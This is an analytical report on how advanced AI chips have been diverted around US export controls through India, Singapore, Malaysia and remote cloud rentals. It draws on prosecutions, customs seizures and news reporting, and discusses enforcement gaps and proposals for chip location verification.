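The American chip controls have mostly not covered India. The October 2022 rule did not require a license to send advanced chips there. When BIS extended the requirement to more countries a year later, it included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not India.

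The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the exception. It put India in the middle tier and would have limited the country to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, according to Kotasthane (2026), in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a paper from an Indian think tank, the Takshashila Institution. In the rule's own units, this is

50,000 × 15,800 = 790 million TPP.

Small buyers would have had more freedom. The Indian newspaper Business Standard noted that each firm could still freely import up to about 1,700 H100s a year, worth roughly $42 million, and could rent computing power abroad. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) warned that the United States might tighten India's limits if Indian companies re-exported chips to Russia.

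The Trump administration dropped the rule before the cap took effect. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains. Kotasthane points out that membership does not guarantee India any particular number of chips.

India is also not among the countries for which BIS introduced a new license requirement in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) reports that, according to an expert, four of them (Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia) were restricted because they serve as transshipment networks. Some chips have gone through India too, but BIS probably left it out because that trade is smaller, and perhaps because India has better standing in Washington.

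### Shreya's shipments to Russia

In October 2024, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues reported for Bloomberg, in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, that Shreya Life Sciences had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August. Two Russian trading companies bought the servers, which were worth $300 million, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*.

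The reporters used data from ImportGenius and NBD, two firms that compile customs records. Such records typically give the names of the buyer and seller, the date, the declared value and a description of the goods. The servers were all the same model, the PowerEdge XE9680, which holds eight AI chips. Specifications for 998 of them showed that they contained H100s:

998 × 8 = 7,984 chips.

The other 113 may have contained H100s or different chips.

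Customs records also suggest that Shreya's servers came from Malaysia. TrendForce's *Indian Drug Company Aids Russia in Accessing NVIDIA Chips Amid Restrictions* (2024) says that India imported 1,407 servers of this model from Malaysia between March and August 2024, enough to account for all of Shreya's exports. Without serial numbers, the records cannot prove that these were the same machines, and they do not show who used the servers in Russia.

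Shreya sent more than 5,500 chips to Russia in five months, a large number compared with earlier forecasts. In 2023, IAPS estimated that smugglers trying to supply China on a large scale could get about 5,500 chips there in 2025, with a range of 150 to 200,000.

Shreya began in Moscow in 1995 as a distributor of medicines and moved into technology exports in September 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024). *NVIDIA AI chips are ending up in Russia via India* puts Shreya's sales of medicines to Russia at about $22 million between January 2022 and August 2024, so five months of server exports were worth almost 14 times as much.

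Shreya was also deeply in debt to Promsvyazbank, a Moscow bank that became the main financier of the Russian arms industry in 2018. The Decoder reports that the bank repeatedly let Shreya delay its repayments, and that in 2022–23 it held 85 percent of the company's liabilities. The debt suggests a motive for the trade but does not show that the bank arranged it.

Dell, Nvidia and AMD said they complied with export controls. Shreya did not answer Bloomberg's questions. It also did not respond to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's invitation to comment, according to the Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions*.

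### Was it legal?

India considered the sales legal because it had not joined the American and European sanctions on Russia. Shreya still needed an Indian export license if the servers were on the SCOMET list, as it would for exports to most other countries. Whether it applied for one is not public.

Nover wrote in *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* that it was unclear what the United States could do unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to middlemen. But an H100 in Mumbai is subject to the EAR whether or not India joins the sanctions, and sending it to Russia requires an American license. Enforcement is harder, since American prosecutors would need to get the people responsible into an American court.

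On October 30, 2024, days after Bloomberg's report, the United States instead imposed financial sanctions on Shreya and 18 other Indian companies over supplies to Russia. The sanctions froze any assets Shreya had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with it. India's foreign ministry responded that, as it understood the matter, the sanctioned companies had not broken Indian law.

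The case shows that an Indian company could obtain thousands of restricted chips and re-export them. It is weaker evidence that the same route would work for China, because Shreya was an established company with Russian customers and debts, and India has friendly relations with Russia. The Indian government has much less reason to tolerate a similar trade with China.

### Nvidia's customer screening

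In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had created a whitelist of customers in parts of Asia. Singal (2026) says in *New rules of AI chip access* that the screening focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. The screening covers who is buying the chips and what they plan to do with them, as well as where the chips are going.

Analysts whom Singal interviewed expected Indian buyers to face delays and more paperwork rather than refusals. Large companies have lawyers and compliance staff, but a startup may struggle to document its owners, customers and planned use of the chips. The analysts expected little effect on the IndiaAI Mission, the government's program to expand access to computing power, because it buys through approved providers. Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research said Nvidia saw India as a growth market rather than an export control risk. The analysts made these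 predictions soon after the report, without figures on actual orders or delays.

Nvidia went further in November and told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report based on three unnamed people and cited in *Nvidia halts chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (Gupta, 2026). Dell and Supermicro told customers in those countries that their orders could not go ahead. It was unclear how long the halt would last, and India was again not on the list.

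### India compared with Malaysia and Singapore

India's data centers are growing quickly from a small base. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on an AI data center hub in the southern city of Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft promised two months later to invest $17.5 billion in India. But Kotasthane put the country's total capacity at only about 1.5 gigawatts in April 2026 and described electricity regulation and delays over land and construction as obstacles. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts under development in Malaysia alone.

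| | India | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for a locally owned buyer of advanced chips, late November 2026 | Generally not required | Required | Required |
| Chinese investment in data centers | Needs government approval | Much more open | Much more open, but land and power are scarce |
| Large Chinese-speaking population | No | Yes | Yes |
| IAPS's 2023 rating for shipping chips to China | Maybe feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
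| Reported purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries | None found | Yes | Yes |

Large orders would also be easier to hide in Malaysia than in India. The Economist reports that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India 50,000 H100s over three years, which would cost $1.25 billion at $25,000 each.

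The new restrictions in Southeast Asia could still push some trade toward India. A Chinese company opening a subsidiary there would need Indian approval to invest and a US license to buy chips. An Indian-owned trader can buy chips for use in India without either, so illegal re-exports by such traders are a more realistic risk than purchases by a Chinese subsidiary.

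## Re-exporting chips from Southeast Asia to China

A server maker usually learns who will use its machines only from the buyer. Before Dell or Super Micro ships servers with advanced AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia, it asks who the end user is, and the buyer often names itself. The paperwork can look the same whether the servers then stay in a local data center or are re-exported to China.

Court and customs records since 2025 describe false statements to manufacturers, customs officers and American inspectors. Most of these accounts are still allegations.

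### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore began investigating after an anonymous tip that servers with Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and possibly on to another country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025.

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege three executives of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly lied to Super Micro by saying that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to others. In July 2026 Singapore also charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies. The police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

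On November 13, 2026, Singapore charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The police say these companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, which EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates to between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight chips, that would be

917 × 8 = 7,336 chips,

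a little under the number that Shreya sent from India to Russia. But the police have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

Shi faces 41 charges for allegedly consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The police argue that Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison.

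To win, the prosecutors must show that the defendants lied to the manufacturers. They don't have to show where the servers ended up, because none of the charges is for exporting chips. The case is therefore better evidence of how buyers got past the manufacturers' checks than of how many chips reached China.

### Malaysia's airport seizures

On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipment was going between two Asian countries, which customs did not name. The servers had been declared as electronic components, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). A Malaysian company that handled the shipment has been called in to help the investigation.

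Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) gives the value in US dollars, which works out at

$12.2 million ÷ 30 ≈ $407,000 per server.

A server with eight recent Nvidia chips would cost about this much. In June, customs had seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at the same airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Each of those servers was worth less than half as much, so they probably contained older or fewer chips.

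Customs suspects that one smuggling network was behind both shipments and links it to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October seizures add up to 102.4 million ringgit, so the other cases were probably small. China is a likely destination, but customs has not said where the chips were going.

### The American prosecutions

The U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), published on November 16, counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars. The largest cases are these:

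| Defendants | Goods | Alleged or admitted conduct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and the Texas company Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Exported or tried to export them illegally between October 2024 and May 2025 | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who ran technology companies in Virginia and New York | Nvidia chips | Allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company | Arrested and charged in late 2025 |
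| Yih-Shyan Liaw of Super Micro and others | About $2.5 billion of servers | Allegedly sold servers through a Southeast Asian company for shipment to China | Liaw awaiting trial; two others at large |
| Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company | More than $300 million of servers | Allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries | Arrested October 1, 2026 |

The guilty pleas of Hsu and Hao Global are the firmest evidence in the table. The U.S. Department of Justice announced them with the charges in a wider investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate export controls and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, according to the American law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the FBI alleges that Lui sold the servers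 to the Chinese government.

In a smaller case in August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran a California company with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China. The company had sent at least 20 shipments to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia, but investigators found that companies in Hong Kong and mainland China had paid for them.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro is a large Californian maker of AI servers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Liaw, the company's co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun.

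According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, prosecutors say Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Super Micro. Prosecutors identified the buyer only as "Company-1" in the indictment. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report for Reuters that the servers allegedly went from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where workers repacked them for shipment to China.

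The indictment put Company-1's purchases from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 at roughly $2.5 billion, and the servers sent to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 at at least $510 million. Reports often give the larger figure as the value of the smuggled servers, but the true total could be anywhere between the two.

If the charges are true, the manufacturer's checks had little chance of working, because the people selling the servers knew that the declared user was false. Prosecutors say the defendants also prepared for inspections by using "dummy" servers, fake copies of machines that had already gone to China (AFP, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026).

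Liaw has pleaded not guilty to the original charges, and Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, and told Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators. Liaw left the company's board the day after the indictment became public.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted servers to China partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company, and its customers. Shao allegedly used companies as fronts to hide who the orders were for, and one of those companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is believed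 to be in China. Sun is not a defendant in this indictment.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese games company in 2023 and soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Prosecutors have not charged the company itself in the United States or in Singapore's case over the 917 servers.

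The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

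Megaspeed cited inspections like this one in its defense. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the company's December 2025 statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no evidence of violations. But the American investigation was still open, and Malaysia's trade ministry later denied that its visits had cleared the company. In 2025 Nvidia called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", which is hard to reconcile with its decision that June to stop selling to Megaspeed.

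In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The count could be strong evidence for Megaspeed if the firm matched the serial numbers of working chips with Nvidia's sales records, but weaker evidence if it only counted servers on racks.

After the December indictment, Megaspeed said that Shao had never been its employee and had no authority to act for it. The company also threatened to sue Shao for using its name, according to *Megaspeed distances itself from Chinese CEO accused in scheme* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Prosecutors have to connect Shao's orders to Megaspeed through evidence that is mostly not yet public.

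Megaspeed says Alice Huang has had no role there since August 2025, while Singapore's government says she downplayed her role at the company to investigators, according to Constantin's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (2026). The New York Times reported in October 2026 that American intelligence agencies believed Huang was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations smears, and Singapore said it had not investigated Huang for espionage.

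### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang but knew her, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

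Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. But his account of Megaspeed had become more cautious. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compares two written statements. On December 1, Huang told House investigators that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In the Senate version, he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and said Nvidia was looking into recent media reports. The second statement could remain true even if a court found that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

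The difference matters because many export violations depend on what the seller knew. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could show what warnings the company received and when. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

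Senators from both parties criticized Nvidia. Elizabeth Warren also blamed the administration, asking "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. The December indictment describes Nvidia's technology as the target of the alleged deception, which gives the company's account limited support, but the indictment does not cover whether Nvidia's checks were good enough.

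### What Malaysia and Singapore control

Neither country enforces American export controls as part of its own law. In July 2025, under pressure from the United States, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export AI chips of US origin or move them through its territory. Exporters must notify the government at least 30 days in advance.

The 2025 permit requirement fills a gap in Malaysia's ordinary list of strategic goods, which largely follows international lists and, like India's, can miss newer AI servers. It also lets customs officers stop a shipment without proving a violation of American law.

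But Malaysia's rule applies only when chips leave or pass through the country. Teoh (2026) notes in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and does not make data centers disclose their end users. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore comply with Malaysian law even when the sale of its servers violates American law.

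Singapore also requires permits for strategic goods, under a list based on international agreements. Its government has said it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but will act against companies that use deception to evade controls they are subject to. This is why its prosecutors charged Aperia's executives with fraud. Because this approach requires a lie, a buyer who made no false statement and then decided to sell the servers to China would be harder to charge.

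Singapore's trade figures can exaggerate how many chips it handles, because many international companies pay for goods there but have them delivered elsewhere. In February 2025 a minister told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. But Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was $130.5 billion, so 1 percent would be about $1.3 billion, enough to buy tens of thousands of chips.

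Cooperation with the United States has been uneven. BIS and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together in 2025. In November 2026, however, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in their own investigation, in which they had asked for information about Super Micro. American prosecutors may have been unwilling to share evidence while preparing the case against Liaw, although neither government has said so.

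Malaysia's trade minister said on November 10, 2026, that Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips and that it had cleared nobody. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would cooperate if asked.

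Malaysia has strong reasons both to cooperate and to avoid frightening investors. Data centers made up almost 44 percent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026. After the Megaspeed revelations, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled while lenders waited for new American rules.

### Why checks miss diverted chips

BIS typically does more than a thousand checks on end users a year, but these have to cover every kind of controlled product and most of the world. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer abroad also generally needs the host government's agreement to inspect a company.

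More officers would help BIS visit data centers sooner and more often, which matters because servers can leave a warehouse in a day. In the Megaspeed case, the on-site check came months after the investigation began, and another year and a half passed before an indictment alleged diversion on the company's behalf.

An inspector on a site visit could also mistake dummy servers for real ones after only looking through a warehouse door or counting the machines on racks. Checking serial numbers is better, but labels can be false. The most reliable check would be to turn on the servers and read the chips' identities electronically, which takes longer and requires technical staff.

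Manufacturers are better placed than BIS to notice some warning signs, such as a new company ordering thousands of chips or a buyer with no data center to put them in. They can also follow up after a sale through repair requests and software support. But they lose a sale each time they refuse an order. According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks.

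Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, Teoh reports. These conditions help supervise rental, but they depend on the partner's own records, so they would not reveal that a partner had sent its servers away and was inventing the customers. Nvidia's reported halt in November 2026 on shipments to four Southeast Asian countries was a much blunter measure.

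### Chips that report their location

The United States could require technology in the chips that verifies their location, instead of relying on buyers and inspectors. IAPS, the research group that forecast chip smuggling in 2023, described a way to do this in 2024. The bipartisan Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification for advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan also recommended exploring the idea.

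Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals are weak inside a data center and easy to fake. The IAPS method instead uses the time a message takes to travel over the internet. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

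No message can travel faster than light, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip cannot be in China. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which makes the true limit closer to 1,000 kilometers. A smuggler could delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

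A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because it may come from a congested network or a roundabout cable route. The method is also less precise near China. Taiwan is only about 130 kilometers from the mainland at the narrowest point, a distance that adds little more than a millisecond to a round trip through fiber, so trusted servers would have to be very close to the data centers there.

Recent Nvidia data-center chips already contain keys for proving their identity, so the company could provide much of the system through software. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional monitoring software that could show customers where their chips were. This could help an honest data center detect theft. But smugglers would not install it, so catching them would require regular reports from every exported chip.

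Nvidia has opposed mandatory controls built into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that customers would stop trusting American technology. These arguments are stronger against a "kill switch", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, than against a signed reply that reveals only a chip's rough location. But people easily confuse the two, and the resulting suspicion is bad for business. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features.

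The proposal also faces technical objections. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from a computer in Malaysia while the chip ran in China. Some data centers also keep their machines off the internet for good reasons, and a disconnected chip cannot reply. A missing reply would give BIS a reason to visit that data center first, though it wouldn't show where the chip had gone. This may be the proposal's main practical benefit, since BIS has too few officers to inspect every data center.

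Older chips would be a problem for years, because many are already in use and their owners may refuse an update. Location checks would also not detect a company in Beijing renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet, since the chip is where its owner says it is.

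## Renting computing power in third countries

A company in Beijing can rent servers in Malaysia instead of buying them through a subsidiary. Until the BIS rule of November 19, 2026, a data center outside China could generally serve such a customer without US permission.

### What a tenant rents

Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and the tenant. One may own the building and supply power and cooling, another may own the servers, and a third may run the cloud service. The tenant pays to use the chips for an agreed time, from an hour to several years. To train a large model, it normally rents whole servers that no other customer uses.

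The tenant's engineers log in over an encrypted connection, install their own software and copy their training data to disks near the chips. Their program feeds the chips small batches of data. Each chip calculates how to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that the model does slightly better on that batch. The chips combine their results, update the weights and take the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. The chips exchange so much data that they need to be close together, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometers away.

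The program regularly saves a copy of the weights in case a machine fails, and the last copy is the finished model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes,

which fits on a cheap portable drive. The tenant can download this file and run the model on other computers, including ones in China with Huawei chips if its engineers adapt the software.

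The tenant can also leave the model in the rented data center and run it there. Then only questions and answers need to cross the border, and a page of text is a few kilobytes. Beijing is about 4,300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal in optical fiber needs at least 0.04 seconds for the round trip, a delay that someone using a chatbot wouldn't notice.

### Eighty terabytes in four suitcases

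In March 2025, four engineers from an unnamed Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. If each server had the usual eight chips, the total would be about 2,400.

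The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the data was abroad. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

The developer had first used this data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and its suppliers began checking end users more strictly, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The engineers also divided the hard drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, rather than packing them all in one as they had on the previous trip.

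These precautions suggest that the developer feared questions, but do not show that it broke US law. Huang and Lin note that the layers of intermediaries made it hard to tell whether anyone had violated US rules. The Malaysian government said it was checking the account, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

The engineers carried the drives because they thought that sending the data over the internet could take months. This would be true only of a slow connection. In bits, the data came to

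80 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits.

A link that carries 10 gigabits per second would need

6.4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 64,000 seconds, or about 18 hours.

The table gives the times for other links, assuming that each runs at full speed and that the results come to 500 gigabytes.

| Link speed | 80 terabytes of data going in | 500 gigabytes of results coming out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 74 days | 11 hours |
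| 1 gigabit per second | 7.4 days | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 18 hours | 7 minutes |

The engineers' estimate fits a link of about 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary home connection. Internet traffic out of China can be slow, but a company that can spend about $115,000 a day on 300 AI servers (2,400 chips at $2 per chip per hour) can probably afford a private international line. The developer could also have sent the data before the rental began, or started training before all of it had arrived.

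Most language models would need less data than this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would be about 59 terabytes at four bytes of text per token. Searching luggage for hard drives would therefore do little to prevent remote training.

### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

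BIS also reasoned that if a customer sent the results of rented computing abroad, the provider was not the exporter, because the customer received the main benefit. For an AI developer, these results include the model's weights. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some powerful models, but BIS removed that control category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

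BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it. A foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country, although BIS added that technology might be exported. DeButts (2014) counts this as BIS's third opinion on cloud computing.

Renting computing power in third countries therefore involved two transactions that generally needed no license. A Malaysian-owned data center could buy the chips because of its location and ownership, and could then rent them to a Chinese company because the chips did not move. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) confirms that the controls did not previously bar remote access from places where the chips could not be sent without a license.

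A provider could still need a license to send controlled software or non-public technical help to a customer. American citizens and companies also needed one for any service they knew would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, including China, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In 2009 BIS said this restriction covered cloud computing even though the service itself was outside the EAR. BIS later extended the restriction to cover support for military intelligence in China and several other countries.

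The weapons exceptions were hard to apply because they depended on what a provider knew about its customers' computing. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see what its customers were running. A provider may know that a customer is training a language model but not whether the model will write advertisements or analyze intercepted messages. The restriction on American services also did not cover a Malaysian company with no American staff, although the company still needed a license to transfer chips for a forbidden use.

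In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models. Huang and Lin describe it as a warning to American companies to take steps to prevent such training. But the guidance required a license only when the parties knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The old opinions are a weaker defense for the largest rentals. BIS wrote the 2009 opinion about a service whose customers drew on a shifting pool of machines, and it warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. If a data center buys a cluster for one Chinese customer that uses all of it for years, the arrangement looks more like leasing equipment, and BIS could argue that the customer is the chips' end user.

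It was also unclear how far BIS could restrict rental without a new law. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote training on American chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, suggests that BIS could have attached conditions to the export of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

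### American clouds in Chinese tender records

Chinese universities and research institutes often publish what they want to buy and who wins the contract. In August 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 of these tender documents from the previous year. It found at least 11 state-linked organizations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), which they accessed through Chinese intermediaries.

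Some of the sums were tiny. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. AWS then charged about $98 an hour for a server with eight H100s, so this would have bought

$28,000 ÷ $98 ≈ 286 hours,

or 12 days on one server. A research institute called Zhejiang Lab planned to spend 184,000 yuan but said it did not go through with the purchase. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which gave it answers from the models but no control over the chips and no copy of the weights.

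The biggest request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A company in Hefei won the contract. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider, so the chips may already have been in China. In May 2024, BIS added the university to the Entity List, partly for acquiring American quantum computing technology that could help the Chinese military.

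AWS said it complied with American law, and Reuters also described cloud access as lawful. The records show that institutions BIS worries about wanted American chips, but not what those institutions did with them.

### INF Tech, ByteDance and Tencent

Later reports describe much larger rentals, mostly outside the United States.

| Chinese customer | Where the chips are | Reported quantity | Status when reported |
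|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | In use in November 2025 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200 chips, a Blackwell model | $1.2 billion contract in December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwell chips | Planned in March 2026 |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200 chips | Under consideration in March 2026 |

INF Tech, the Chinese startup that used the servers Aivres sold to Indonesia, develops AI for finance and health, according to Tom's Hardware. The servers came in 32 racks of 72 chips each, for a total of 2,304 chips. PC Gamer reports that the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the racks after securing INF Tech as a customer. Chinese demand therefore helped bring the chips to Indonesia.

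ByteDance's plan was more than 15 times as large. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia for more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted to use them for AI research outside China and to meet demand from customers around the world.

Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so this would have been a 25-fold expansion. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* says it was not clear who was paying. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and the article infers that serving ByteDance was probably Aolani's main business. Nvidia said it did not object to the plan.

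The March reports do not show that Aolani received all 36,000 chips. BIS has since required licenses for advanced chip sales to companies like Aolani and for rentals on this scale.

Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Smaller investors have also put money into the business. In January 2025, Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers after finding customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. Ooi told Huang and Lin that the fund's managers had advised investors to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

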